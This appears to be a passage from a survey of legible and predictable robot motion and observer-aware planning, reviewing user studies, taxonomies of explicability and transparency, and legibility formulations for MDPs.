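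They also model objects that block the view. While the robot is hidden, the observer estimates its position from where she last saw it and how much time has passed. Changing the hidden part of the path can't affect her estimate, so the legibility gradient there is zero. Once the robot reappears, its hidden route drops out of the formula for the goal's probability. The robot can therefore take a nearly straight path while out of sight and use the trajectory cost it saves to exaggerate more where the observer can see it. When the screen had a small window, the program sent the robot past it, because a glimpse of the robot there raised the probability of the correct goal.

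People guessed the goal more accurately from both kinds of adjusted path, but with a simulated arm fewer than half of their guesses were correct even after the adjustment. Nikolaidis and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out information real observers have. People can judge depth from the surroundings, and can sometimes work out where a hidden hand is from the angle of the arm or the noise of its motors.

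Other planners make staying in view part of the objective. *Legibot* (Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani, 2024) counts only the parts of the path within a person's field of view and adds a cost that encourages a service robot to stay there. In one of Yammanuru and colleagues' simulations, a path optimised for an all-seeing observer bypassed the area that the actual observer could see. Its legibility score for her was 0.333, while the straight line scored 0.440. A planner that accounted for her field of view scored 0.452, only slightly better than the straight line, because staying in her view meant moving towards the wrong goals.

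## How people read robot motion in experiments

The legibility score estimates how soon an observer will recognise a robot's goal, based on assumptions about how observers reason. Researchers test it by showing people a robot moving toward one of several objects and asking which one it is going for. If the model is right, people should give the right answer sooner when the robot exaggerates its path than when it moves directly.

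### The same reach by three actors

Dragan and Srinivasa made a pair of videos for each of three actors: a simulated dot, a two-armed mobile robot called HERB, and a person. Both videos showed the actor reaching for one of two nearby objects. One showed a direct path, which had the higher predictability score. The other showed a path that swung out to the side, which had the higher legibility score. They slowed the videos down, and they cropped out the person's head so that viewers could not follow the person's gaze.

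The experiment had 432 participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Some knew the goal in advance, drew the path they expected, and rated from 1 to 7 how well each video matched it. The others stopped a video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. A wrong answer scored 0, and a right answer scored higher the earlier it came.

Both predictions held on average. The direct path matched people's expectations better, by 0.8 points. People's guesses about the goal scored 6.75 for the exaggerated path, compared with 5.73 for the direct path and 2.5 for random answers. But both effects were small, with the choice of path explaining only about 2% of the variation in people's answers in each case.

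The results also differed between actors. HERB's direct path was no closer to what people expected than its exaggerated one, and many of them had drawn a curve themselves. HERB was also the two-armed robot whose reach five people predicted in five different ways. One of them thought its hand was so big that it would swing wide to avoid knocking over the other object, and another expected the arm to move one joint at a time. (For the human actor, Dragan and Srinivasa report that the direct path matched expectations better, but the p-value they print, 0.28, supports this only if it is a misprint for 0.028.)

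Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that they assumed the wrong cost function for HERB's viewers, and they think the effects were small mainly because the right one is hard to find. Their explanation is plausible, but it makes the model hard to refute, because one can explain almost any failed prediction by saying the observer expected something else.

Exaggeration helped least when the actor was human. Viewers usually guessed correctly but took longer to answer. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that people have such firm expectations about human movement that even a slightly odd reach makes them hesitate.

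### How much exaggeration helps

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the trust region, which limits how inefficient an exaggerated path may be, with seven videos of a dot moving to one of two goals. The tightest limit allowed only the predictable path, and the others ranged from 10 to 320. Each of 297 people watched one 28-second video and stopped it when they felt sure of the goal.

The guessing score rose until the limit reached 40, and every path with a limit of 20 or more scored significantly higher than the predictable one. This effect was much larger than in the first experiment and explained about 20% of the variation. Above 40 the score levelled off. Dragan and Srinivasa had expected it to fall, but it did not fall significantly.

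People answered differently at the highest limit, tending to stop the video almost at once or wait until the end, which suggested that the middle of the path confused them. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore showed 90 people the first half of a path and asked them to guess the goal and rate their confidence. Confidence was higher with a limit of 40 than with 320. (The printed p-value, 0.45, is almost certainly a misprint, since the test statistic implies a value below 0.05.) People who saw the most exaggerated path were also much more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal, as one would expect if observers consider goals other than these two.

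The abstract of Dragan and Srinivasa's 2013 paper describes this as a significant drop in confidence outside the trust region. The evidence comes from a single path with a limit of 320, eight times the best limit of 40, so it does not show where between those limits the confusion begins.

### Filling tea orders with a robot

Recognising a robot's goal sooner may not help a person finish a shared job sooner. Dragan and her co-authors tested this with 18 people from the local community, who worked beside HERB to fill tea orders. HERB reached for one of several coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and collect the ingredients from bins of the same colour. Each participant did the task with legible, predictable and functional motion, all of the same duration. The functional motion was planned only to reach the cup without hitting anything.

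The main comparison used the third of four orders, in which the cups stood far from the robot and close together. People recognised the right cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster. They were significantly slower with functional motion than with either of the other two. In the first order, the cups were far apart and legible motion had no advantage over predictable motion, as the model implies.

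The time saved did not clearly shorten the whole task. Fifteen people finished sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, but the average difference was not significant. Some participants who identified the cup early looked back at the robot to check, so they took longer to collect the ingredients.

Twelve participants preferred the legible motion. On a 7-point scale, they gave it 6.61 for how easy it was to predict the robot's target, compared with 6 for predictable motion. Ratings of trust, fluency and capability also tended to be higher for legible motion, but not significantly, and people felt equally safe with both. Functional motion was rated significantly worse on every scale. This gap is probably larger than usual because the researchers generated several functional paths and chose the one with the lowest legibility score.

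Some participants saw intentions in the functional motion, although the planner had produced its odd turns at random. One said the robot "appeared to be searching before selecting a cup", and another felt tricked. One person preferred the functional motion. Another participant noticed that the cups came in the same order each time and so recognised the goal quickly despite the functional motion, which shows that a good prior can make up for an unclear path.

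### When a straight path works as well

Other researchers have found no advantage for curved paths. In *An Experimental Study for Identifying Features of Legible Manipulator Paths*, Zhao, Shome and colleagues seated 30 people in front of a real Baxter robot as it reached for one of ten cups in a row. Participants turned a pointer towards the cup they thought the robot would take, and the researchers recorded when the pointer settled on the right one. Each person watched 150 reaches of five kinds.

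People were quickest to identify the right cup when the hand moved in a straight line and pointed at the cup, and second quickest when it pointed at the cup but followed a curved path. Zhao and colleagues had not expected the straight path to be faster, and they suggest that a curve is more likely to confuse people when there are so many cups. However, none of their tests found a significant difference between the two paths. The direction the hand pointed had a clearer effect. People took significantly longer to settle on the right cup when the hand followed the same straight line but pointed down at the table.

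This is less of a problem for the legibility model than it may seem, because the model favours a straight path when the goal has neighbours on both sides. Zhao and colleagues based their curves on earlier examples with two objects and did not optimise them for ten objects.

Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018), in *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, began by asking 14 people to reach for one of two bottles, once while the experimenter ignored them and once while he watched and they tried to show which bottle they wanted. When trying to communicate, people moved more slowly, opened their hand fully earlier in the reach, and often changed how they grasped the bottle. They rarely exaggerated the path, except when one bottle partly blocked the other.

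The researchers then gave these cues to a simulated arm in every combination and showed the videos to 30 people. The table gives the average share of the video that had played when people guessed. Wrong guesses counted as 1, so lower is better.

| Cues in the robot's motion | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.533 |
| Exaggerated path only | 0.629 |
| Changed grasp only | 0.515 |
| Exaggerated path and changed grasp | 0.493 |
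| Slower motion, earlier hand opening and changed grasp | 0.458 |
| All four | 0.444 |

Exaggeration made guesses worse unless the grasp changed as well. Kebüde and colleagues point out that viewers saw a flat video from one side, and that the arm always swung sideways, away from the other object. They had also copied the movement from one of their human participants, so the experiment shows that a fixed swing can make guesses worse, but it doesn't test an optimised path. The scoring may also favour slow motion, because if two people answer after the same number of seconds, the one watching the longer video gets the better score.

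How human-like a robot looks may also matter. In *Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion* (2016), Bodden, Rakita and colleagues compared several methods and found that the best one depended on the arm's design and the measure of success. According to Kebüde and colleagues, simple and straight motions in that study could be as expressive as legible ones, depending on the robot's human likeness. In *A flexible optimization-based method for synthesizing intent-expressive robot arm motion* (2018), the same team reported that people collaborated better with robots that used its new method than with those that used earlier ones.

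### Comparing the scores with people's guesses

Most of these experiments compare only a few paths, which is a weak test of a formula meant to score any path. Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, instead applied ten scores from six papers to the same movements and checked how well each score matched the share of people who guessed the goal correctly.

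In the first test, 640 people watched videos of a real robot arm reaching for one of three objects. The arm made eight different movements, one of them designed to mislead, and the videos stopped after 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the movement. Most correlations between the scores and people's guesses were around 0.5 in size. Some had the wrong sign because those scores penalise long paths, while people guess better once they have seen more of a path. The same pattern could make other scores look better than they are, because a score that rises as the hand approaches its goal will correlate with people's guesses even if it does not distinguish clear paths from unclear ones.

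In the second test, 102 people saw the first half of two simulated movements from one of three angles. The angle affected their guesses, but most of the scores do not account for it. Dragan and Srinivasa's score correlated negatively with how well people guessed because it rated the straight path as more legible, while people guessed better from the other. With only two paths, one wrong ranking is enough to produce a negative correlation, so this result is weak evidence against the score in general.

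The score of Nikolaidis and colleagues accounts for the viewing angle, but it did worse than most of the others in this test because it builds on the score that produced the wrong ranking. Wallkötter and colleagues recommend a score by Bodden and colleagues that uses the hand's direction of motion. The test used each score's published settings, so some of the others might improve with tuning.

### Observers who are moving or busy

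Dragan's tea task was unusual because it gave the observer something to do. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* criticises earlier research for relying on people who watch passively and pay full attention. In its two studies, each with 45 people, participants walked between boards at either end of a hallway, putting stickers on them, while a robot came towards the participants.

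When the robot's motion showed which side it would pass on, people walked more smoothly than when it showed its destination. They also found the robot more competent and less demanding, especially if it updated its choice of side as they moved. In a hallway, the efficient path to one end rules out the other, so signalling the destination gives a pedestrian almost no new information. When the second study added a distraction, people still walked more smoothly with legible motion, but their ratings no longer consistently favoured it.

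Legible motion also helped people who shared control of a robot arm. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, 20 people used a simulation and 15 used a physical arm that moved to show which object it had inferred they wanted. They understood the robot's prediction better and spent less effort on steering than with ordinary assistance. A user who sees that the prediction is correct can let go of the joystick.

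Words can announce a robot's intention much more clearly than motion. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 people short videos of a four-legged robot and asked what it would do next. The robot's route stayed the same within each scene, but its signals varied.

| Signal | Correct predictions | Average confidence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 4.7 |
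| Leaning, bowing and other body movements | 44% | 4.2 |
| Lights | 58% | not stated |
| Spoken words | 82% | above 5.5 |
| Written words | 88% | above 5.5 |

With six possible answers, 14% is about what random guessing would produce. Body movements tripled the accuracy but made people slightly less confident. Legible motion should improve both, but Cohen and colleagues had not optimised the movements for legibility. The words were easy to interpret, since a phrase such as "turning left" practically gives the answer. They might work less well in a noisy street or with someone who does not know the language.

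### Robots that are still learning

All the robots so far already knew how to reach their goals. A robot that is still learning makes many moves that serve no goal efficiently, which breaks the model's central assumption. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, studied how people interpret such a robot's behavior. After interviewing nine people, they showed 34 others videos from early, middle and late stages of training. In one task, a simulated cleaning robot had to remove dirt and reach an exit without breaking vases. In the other, a robot arm had to push a box of medication across a table.

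People could tell that the robots were improving, and their estimates of progress followed the real learning curves. They were less reliable at judging what the robots were trying to do. The arm's reward depended only on the box's distance from the target and whether it was delivered. Participants had read a description of the rewards, but some still wrote that the robot wanted to place the box safely for the patient. An interviewee also thought that a simulated character wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward did not include safety. Hilpert and colleagues conclude that people project their own understanding of a task onto the robot.

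Observers of the early videos also often explained wasted moves by saying that the robot's goal was to learn about its surroundings. By the last stage, this answer had almost disappeared. A list of possible destinations would not include this goal. Participants may have given such answers because they were asked directly what goals the robot had, although some replied that it had none.

### What the experiments cover

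Most of these experiments involved a single movement that lasted a few seconds, or up to half a minute in slowed-down video. Zhao and colleagues used ten cups as possible goals, but the other reaching experiments used two to four goals, all visible to the observer. Most participants were online workers or people from around a university, with little experience of robots. In Kebüde and colleagues' second experiment, for example, 25 of the 30 participants had only seen robots in videos.

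People who work with a robot every day may read its motion differently from newcomers. Participants in Zhao and colleagues' study recognised targets faster as the session went on, and improved most on the path that had been hardest to read at first. Dragan notes that observers' expectations change as they get used to a robot, which changes what motion counts as legible.

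## Explicability, legibility, predictability and transparency compared

Researchers in robotics and automated planning separately studied behaviour that reveals an agent's intentions, and they used some terms for several different properties and gave some properties more than one name. Dragan and Srinivasa noted that Lichtenthäler and Kirsch had defined legible motion as motion that both reveals a robot's intention and matches expectations, although the two can conflict. MacNally and colleagues called a plan transparent if it revealed the agent's goal, a property Dragan would have called legibility. Zhang and colleagues, in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015), measured what they called explicability by the task labels people could attach to a robot's actions.

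Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, sorted these uses into a taxonomy. They first separate the agent's own model from the observer's model of the agent. Each model contains a starting state, a goal, and the available actions with their costs. The agent plans with its own model, but the observer judges the plan with hers. Suppose the airport's robot porter keeps away from the side walls because its arm sticks out. An officer who doesn't know about the arm would see the porter's best route as a pointless detour.

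The notions differ in what the observer knows and what she is still unsure of.

| Notion | What the observer knows | What is uncertain | What the agent aims for | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicability | The goal, and a model of the agent that may be wrong | Whether the behaviour fits her model | A plan as close as possible to one she expects | None named |
| Legibility | A list of possible goals | Which goal is the true one | As few remaining goals as possible | Goal obfuscation, or privacy |
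| Transparency | A list of possible goals | Which goal is the true one | The same as legibility | The same as legibility |
| Plan predictability | The goal and the plan so far | The rest of the plan | As few ways to finish as possible | Plan obfuscation |

Explicability, legibility, predictability and transparency are all matters of degree. The observer may also be wrong about the agent's goal. A robot porter's plan is still explicable if it walks to the expected gate in the expected way, even if its real purpose is to map the hall.

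### Making the rest of a plan easy to guess

Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, give plan predictability a probabilistic form. A plan's t-predictability is the probability that an observer who knows the goal and has seen the first t actions will correctly guess all the others. If she expects low-cost behaviour, this is

$$\mathcal{P}_t = \frac{\exp(-\beta\, c_{\text{rest}})}{\sum_{r} \exp(-\beta\, c_r)}$$

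where $c_{\text{rest}}$ is the cost of the actions the robot has left, and the sum covers every way r of finishing the task from that point.

In one example a robot has to visit five targets. The shortest tour begins at target 5, which makes target 4 the obvious next stop but leaves the order of the other three unclear. If the robot begins at target 1, an observer can be fairly sure that it will continue to 2, 3, 4 and 5. Unlike a legible planner, which starts with a fixed goal to convey, this planner chooses the beginning and end of the plan together so that an observer can infer the end from the beginning.

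The formula leaves out the cost of the first t actions, so the planner can choose a very odd beginning if it makes the rest clear, as it can with the legibility score. Fisac and colleagues show a plan optimised for t = 2 whose first move seems irrational.

In an online test of t-predictability, 200 people watched simulated robots visit up to two targets, then clicked on the remaining targets in the order they expected the robot to visit them. People guessed the order significantly better when the robot had planned for t-predictability, and their success rate correlated at 0.87 with the chance of success the model predicted. The benefit in an average layout is probably smaller, because the researchers picked layouts where the theory predicted the largest gains. In a second study, people who worked alongside a physical robot did the task more effectively with the t-predictable planner and preferred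 it to the efficient one.

### Four routes to the same gate

The airport hall can show how the notions differ. Suppose the porter is going to the right gate, and a footbridge now runs above the central aisle. Going over the footbridge, it takes six steps to get from the entrance to the middle of the far wall, and two more to reach the gate. The table assumes that the officer expects short routes. For legibility, she starts by considering the two gates equally likely and compares costs with β = 1. For the other two notions, she already knows the gate.

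| Route | Steps | Probability of the right gate after two steps | Shortest ways to finish after two steps | Explicable | Legible | Plan-predictable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central aisle: four ahead, two right | 6 | 0.50 | 6 | Yes | No | No |
| Side wall: two right, four ahead | 6 | 0.98 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zigzag: right, ahead, right, ahead, left, ahead, right, ahead | 8 | 0.88 | 4 | No | Yes | No |
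| Footbridge, then two right | 8 | 0.50 | 1 | No | No | Yes |

The walk up the central aisle wouldn't surprise anyone who knew the gate, but it doesn't reveal the gate until the fifth step. The zigzag stays on the right-hand side, so its destination is fairly clear throughout, but it wastes two steps for no visible reason. On the footbridge, an officer who knows the gate can predict every remaining step and still wonder why the porter went that way.

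The answers also depend on when the officer judges. After four steps up the central aisle, only one shortest way to finish remains, so that route has become predictable. The zigzag looks perfectly explicable until its fifth step. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore distinguish an observer who follows the plan as it happens from one who reviews it afterwards. Predictability has little meaning for the second observer if she saw everything, because nothing is left to predict.

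### Where predictable motion belongs

Chakraborti and colleagues list Dragan's predictable motion under plan predictability, but it is closer to explicability. Motion is predictable in Dragan's sense when the whole path matches what the observer expects, even if its first part doesn't help the observer guess the rest.

Dragan scores a path of cost C as exp(−C). Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021) show in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* that a plan's explicability is proportional to exp(−βC) when the observer has one model of the agent and expects roughly efficient behaviour. Under those conditions, the two scores rank plans in the same order.

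Fisac and colleagues describe Dragan's predictability as the special case of their measure with t = 0, when the observer has seen nothing. This is also correct, because before the first action the plans she most expects are the easiest to guess. But a plan can match her expectations and still be hard to guess. All fifteen shortest walks to the right gate are fully explicable, yet an officer who knew the gate would guess the correct walk at most one time in fifteen. Once she has seen part of the plan, the ranking of plans by expectation can also differ from the ranking by ease of guessing, as it does for the footbridge.

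### Privacy and security

A plan is private if what the observer sees fits several goals. Security is stricter, and it applies to the planning program as well as the plan. A secure program produces the same observations whichever of the possible goals it is given.

Every secure plan is private, but the reverse does not always hold. Suppose a program hides goal 1 with a route that fits goals 1, 2 and 3, and hides goal 2 with another route that fits only goals 2 and 3. Both routes are private, but an observer with a copy of the program can run it on each goal and learn that it never uses the first route for goal 2.

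(The taxonomy adds some confusion of its own here. In the text, Chakraborti and colleagues use "simulation" for hiding the truth and "dissimulation" for showing something false, but in their table "dissimulation" is another name for hiding the goal.)

### Controlled observability

Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, treat revealing and hiding as two versions of one problem, which they call controlled observability planning. The observer knows the agent's possible actions but watches through coarse sensors, so different actions can produce the same signal. After the agent has finished, the observer uses the signals to work out every state the world could be in. The agent chooses its plan to control which states those are.

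| | Hiding | Revealing |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | A k-ambiguous plan fits at least k goals | A j-legible plan fits at most j goals |
| The plan, when the observer knows the goal | An ℓ-diverse plan produces signals that fit at least ℓ plans, all at least a distance d apart | An m-similar plan produces signals that fit at least m plans, all within a distance d of each other |

One of the distance measures is the fraction of actions that appear in only one of the two plans. If the plans contain four different actions in total and have one in common, the distance is 0.75.

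Suppose a robot is building a chair or a table, and an observer can see only what type of part it is holding. Both have legs, so a legible plan for the chair starts with the seat or the back. The same search program can find plans that hide the goal and plans that reveal it. To hide the goal, it favours steps that bring the decoy goals closer in the observer's set of possible states, and to reveal it, it favours steps that keep the unwanted goals far away. Finding these plans is EXPSPACE-complete in general, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory.

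Kulkarni and colleagues demonstrated the method with a Fetch robot adding sugar to a cup while a person watched. To hide the ingredient, the robot asked the person to stir, which distracted them while it picked up an unlabelled container. To reveal it, the robot asked the person to pass the labelled sugar. The second plan is a weak example of communicating through behaviour, because the request names the ingredient.

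Kulkarni and colleagues also ran the program on 35 standard planning problems. Plans that hid the goal were longer than plans that revealed it, averaging 9.3 observations against 6.9 in a block-stacking domain, because the agent added moves just to waste time. The program found no legible plan for four problems. They call these unsolvable, but they ran only the first stage of their search, which may have missed solutions to some of them.

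Their notion of legibility is much weaker than Dragan's, because it counts the goals still possible at the end of the plan and ignores how early the others were ruled out. Under this definition, all four routes to the right gate are equally legible to an officer with a full view of the hall, since each ends at that gate. The m-similar plan is an odd opposite of the ℓ-diverse one, because its signals must fit at least two plans. A plan whose signals fit no other plan fails the definition, even though it would give the observer more information.

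*Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (2019), a follow-up by the same three researchers, considers a friendly and a hostile observer who watch the same agent. The agent looks for a plan that lets the friend narrow the agent's goal down to a few possibilities but leaves the enemy with many.

### Objections and revisions

The taxonomy's definitions of explicability and plan predictability assume that the observer knows the agent's goal, while its definition of legibility assumes that she doesn't. But a real observer may be both unsure of the goal and surprised by the agent's behavior. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet studied the properties together, and they ask how an observer reasons once she stops believing that the agent is rational.

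Sreedharan and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the taxonomy, responded with a single Bayesian framework. The observer considers several models of the agent, plus an extra hypothesis that none of them is true. This hypothesis gives every behaviour the same small likelihood, much like the "something else" that limits exaggeration in robot motion. Explicability is the total probability of the observer's models, excluding the extra hypothesis, and legibility is the total probability of those models that share the agent's true goal.

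Legibility can therefore never exceed explicability, and Sreedharan and colleagues conclude that inexplicable plans are also illegible. Their conclusion holds only as a matter of degree. With the same weights as before (0.01 for "something else" and a factor of e for each wasted step), explicability is 0.93 and legibility 0.92 at the end of the zigzag, so two wasted steps do little harm. With six, both fall to about 0.20. Walking four squares up the central aisle gives an explicability of 0.995 but a legibility of only 0.50, because the officer is sure the porter is going to one of the gates but can't tell which.

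The framework also suggests that explicable behaviour can leave people with a false model of the agent. If the porter keeps close to the wall despite its protruding arm because people expect it to, the officer never learns about the arm. Sreedharan and colleagues compare such behaviour to a white lie. The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), from the same research group, accordingly separates behaviour that changes the observer's model, such as legible plans and explanations, from behaviour that follows the observer's existing model, such as explicable and predictable plans. It also extends legibility from goals to any feature of the agent's model.

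When actions have random outcomes, an observer can't foresee the whole plan, so the definition of predictability needs another revision. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) defines predictability one step at a time and splits it in two. An agent is action-predictable if the observer can guess its next action, and state-predictable if the observer can guess its next state. On a wet floor, a porter that always tries to go straight ahead would be highly action-predictable but less state-predictable, because it might slip.

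Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, reduce the vocabulary further. They give the observer a model with the same structure as the agent's and measure how far the two diverge. Comparing the goals in the two models gives legibility, and comparing the plans gives predictability. They also warn about the umbrella term for all these properties, "interpretability". In machine learning it usually means that an expert can inspect a system and understand how it reaches its decisions, which may not help someone watching a robot cross a room.

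New definitions don't settle how to measure what people expect. Chakraborti and colleagues doubt that Zhang's task labels measure expectations, because someone may see what each action is for without having expected the plan. They also point out that people who rate a robot's plan may be reporting what they would like it to do. The porter's detour can become explicable once people are used to it, even if the robot behaves exactly as before. The officer will still need legible behaviour to know which gate the robot is going to.

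## Legible policies in Markov decision processes

Planners of legible motion choose one path and assume that the robot will follow it exactly. An agent that crosses a wet floor or stacks blocks that may fall must also know what to do when an action goes wrong, so it needs a policy. To make the policy legible, a designer can reward the agent for making its goal easy to infer and solve the resulting MDP. The reward can depend on the current action alone or on everything the observer has seen, and this choice largely determines how hard the problem is to solve.

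### Rewarding each action for what it reveals

Faria, Melo and Paiva (2022), in *Guess what I'm doing*, take the simpler option and call their model the policy-legible MDP. They start with one ordinary MDP for each goal. Solving it gives the value $Q_g(s,a)$, the total reward that an agent with goal g can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. The legible reward for an action is the probability it gives the true goal, g*, when the observer starts with equal odds:

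$$r_{\text{leg}}(s,a) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_{g^*}(s,a))}{\sum_g \exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a))}$$

The sharpness β sets how strongly differences in value affect the probability. With two goals and β = 1, an action worth −4 under both goals scores 0.5. An action worth −4 under the true goal and −6 under the other scores $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 0.88.

The agent then solves another MDP with the same states and actions but with the legible reward in place of the task reward. Because it adds up this reward over future steps, it may take an unclear action now to reach a state where its later actions will be clear. An ordinary MDP can be solved in polynomial time, so the method stays practical when actions have random outcomes.

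The formula compares the value of one action across goals, whereas Baker and colleagues' rule first compares the action with the alternatives for the same goal. This difference matters when one goal is nearer than the others. Suppose the airport hall has its café again, four steps ahead of the entrance, and a porter going to the right gate first steps right. With β = 1, Baker and colleagues' rule gives the right gate a probability of 0.73, but the legible reward is 0.47. The café is so close that every first step, even one away from it, has a fairly high value for someone going there, and the formula counts that value as evidence for the café.

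A wasted step also reduces the reward by the same amount whatever the goal, so it cancels out. Without the café, the left gate is always four steps further than the right gate from anywhere along the right-hand wall. Walking up alongside the wall and bumping into it therefore both score 0.98. Faria and colleagues discount future rewards, which makes actions near the true goal score higher. But if the rewards stop when the porter arrives, the porter can still gain by never arriving.

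### Rewarding the observer's belief

*Maximizing Plan Legibility in Stochastic Environments* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2020) introduced the legible MDP, in which the reward depends on the observer's beliefs. Each state combines the state of the world with the probabilities the observer gives to the goals, which the planner updates after every action using Baker and colleagues' rule. At each step, the agent receives a penalty equal to the distance between the observer's belief and certainty about the true goal. With two goals, the penalty is 0.71 when she gives the true goal a probability of 0.5, and 0.17 when she gives it 0.88.

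In one example an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell ARMS, and the observer thinks it may be spelling RAMS. Putting a block down fails one time in ten. The quickest plan for either word begins by unstacking the S, so the observer can't tell from that move which word the agent is spelling. The most legible policy begins by putting the R on the A, which makes RAMS take longer to spell.

Miura and Zilberstein point out that such a policy can be arbitrarily bad at the task itself. In their traffic example, a driver who wants to show that she isn't yielding may keep going even when the car ahead slows down. They therefore limit how much value the agent may give up at each step:

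$$V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a) \le \delta$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the value of acting optimally from s. This is easier to compute than a limit on the whole policy, but it is also weaker. In the airport, bumping into a wall wastes one step, so δ = 1 would allow the porter to do it at every step. The trust region for robot motion, by contrast, limits the cost of the whole path.

A year later, Miura and Zilberstein's *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* extended the idea beyond goals with the observer-aware MDP (OAMDP). The designer specifies a set of types the agent might have (such as goals or capabilities), a rule that turns the history into the observer's belief about the type, and a reward that depends on this belief. A robot can then plan to pick up an awkward block and put it down again to show that it can lift it.

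Another example uses a maze with two goals, A and B. An agent going to A starts a detour by stepping south. The observer's model gives this step a probability of about 0.08 if the goal is A and 0.05 if it is B, so the step raises the probability of A from 0.5 to only about 0.6. The agent has to continue the detour to make A much clearer, but the detour also makes it look more like an agent that moves at random. When Miura and Zilberstein added a penalty for looking random, the agent made a smaller detour.

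### Why the history matters

Suppose a robot receives a penalty of 1 − p at every step, where p is the probability the observer assigns to its true goal, plus a penalty for the length of its route. At a junction, it can take a direct corridor, which takes three steps and reveals nothing until the end, or a detour, which adds 1 to the length penalty but makes the observer certain immediately. If p is 0.5 at the junction, the corridor's uncertainty penalty is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, so the robot should take the detour. If its earlier actions have raised p to 0.9, that penalty is only 0.3, so the corridor is better.

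The robot is at the same junction in both cases, so a policy based only on its position must get one of them wrong. A policy-legible MDP treats both cases the same, because it scores each action as if the observer had seen nothing before it.

If the observer uses Bayes' rule, her current belief summarises the history, and the agent can plan over pairs of states and beliefs. But the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and each may produce a different belief. Miura and Zilberstein prove that planning a fixed number of steps ahead for a Bayesian observer is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory. Polynomial memory is enough because a program can examine the tree of possible outcomes one branch at a time. The problem remains NP-hard, meaning that no polynomial-time method is known, even if every action's outcome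 is certain or the policy can depend only on the current state.

The OAMDP is still simpler than a general multi-agent model, in which the observer also acts and each side reasons about the other. However, an OAMDP agent doesn't consider how the observer will respond, so it can't decide against being legible when legibility wouldn't help it.

In practice, planners use approximations. In *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs*, Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein (2024) divide the possible beliefs into a regular grid. One of their algorithms concentrates on promising states and, when stopped early, gives answers about as good as those of an existing method. Unlike that method, the new algorithms have theoretical guarantees. In *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication*, Miura and Zilberstein let the agent send messages, so it can plan its messages and actions together.

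### When the observer sees only part of the route

Lepers and colleagues extend the OAMDP to an observer who has only partial sight. The agent knows what the observer has seen, so it can choose where to appear. One test maze has three possible goals and a single row of squares that the observer can see. An agent bound for the left goal crosses this row at its leftmost square, then steps back into view several times before continuing, because this raises the probability the observer assigns to the left goal. Disappearing from that square also helps, since an agent going elsewhere might have appeared in the next visible square instead. In another maze, the observer has only a 50% chance of noticing the agent in a visible square, and the agent takes a longer path that passes through more visible squares.

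Each move costs 0.01. The legible policy had an expected task cost of 0.15 for the left goal and 0.18 for the middle goal, compared with 0.13 and 0.11 for the shortest routes. It reduced the total penalty for uncertainty and movement from 4.12 to 3.59 for the left goal and from 3.56 to 3.10 for the middle one, about 13% in each case. The shortest route is a fairer comparison than the baseline Lepers and colleagues emphasise, which sometimes takes a wrong step and makes the gains larger.

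Some policies never reach the goal. If the agent loses reward only when the observer is unsure or mistaken, it can wander with almost no penalty once she is nearly certain. Even if it wanders forever, the total penalty may be small. For example, a penalty that starts at 0.5 and halves at each step never adds up to more than 1. In one maze, Lepers and colleagues rewarded an agent for making its next action easy to guess. The agent kept choosing "down" in a hidden square while the observer, who thought it was somewhere else, guessed every action correctly.

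The remedy is to add a small multiple of the ordinary task reward:

$$R' = R_{\text{belief}} + \lambda R_{\text{task}}, \qquad \lambda > 0$$

As long as every step has a task cost, an endless walk now has infinite total cost, so a policy that reaches the goal must be better. This argument requires later costs to count in full, but the experiments discounted them by 1% per step, so an endless series of moves costing 0.01 each would add up to only 1. The added cost still made the agents reach the goal. It does not ensure a sensible route, since the agent that kept stepping back into view did so despite already incurring this cost.

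Planning a fixed number of steps ahead for a Bayesian observer is still PSPACE-complete when partial observability is added.

### Acting only to inform

Before the OAMDP, MacNally, Lipovetzky and colleagues planned over an observer's beliefs in *Action Selection for Transparent Planning* (2018). They used a partially observable MDP, which usually models an agent that is unsure of the state of the world. In their version, the agent knows the state and the observer is uncertain. The agent looks for actions that will lead the observer to consider the agent's true goal the best explanation of what she has seen.

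To predict the observer's beliefs, the agent runs a goal-recognition program, which MacNally and colleagues call an observer stereotype. They tested three. The first keeps only goals that have an optimal plan consistent with the observed actions. The second is Ramírez and Geffner's comparison of plan costs. The third counts how many of a goal's landmarks the actions have achieved, and gives less weight to goals that share landmarks with others. The agent can exaggerate very little under the first stereotype, because a single wasted step rules out even the true goal.

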